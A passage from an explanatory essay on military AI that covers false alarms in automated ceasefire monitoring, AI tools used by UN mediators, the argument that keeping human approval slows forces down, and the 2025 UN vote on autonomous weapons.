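False alarms would be a problem too. If a system examined 10,000 vehicles a day and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 100 false alarms a day, alongside one or two real breaches. People would have to check each alarm before it reached a government that might retaliate. The images could also supply target coordinates, so a third party would have to hold them.

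Vision of Humanity reports that UN mediators have used AI in places including Libya, Yemen and Lebanon. One tool lets them process submissions from hundreds of people almost at once. Investment in such work is between a thousand and ten thousand times smaller than investment in the most advanced AI.

### The cost of holding back alone

Officials who oppose limits say an opponent without limits will win. According to Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) argues that human delays severely degrade forces that depend on many autonomous systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who favour regulation, accept that governments resist one-sided rules for this reason.

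The objection is strong where both sides are hunting each other's mobile weapons. On the front in Ukraine, a crew that waits an hour for approval may lose its target or its own drone. The objection is much weaker for fixed sites. General Caine's figures suggest that before the campaign in Iran began, the Americans already knew of some 9,000 of the 13,000 targets they struck there. Checking the image of a building that has stood for ten years takes staff time, but the delay is unlikely to lose the target.

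Mutual limits would avoid the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but states aren't close to agreeing on them. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution that raised concerns about autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained, and all four are developing or already using such weapons.
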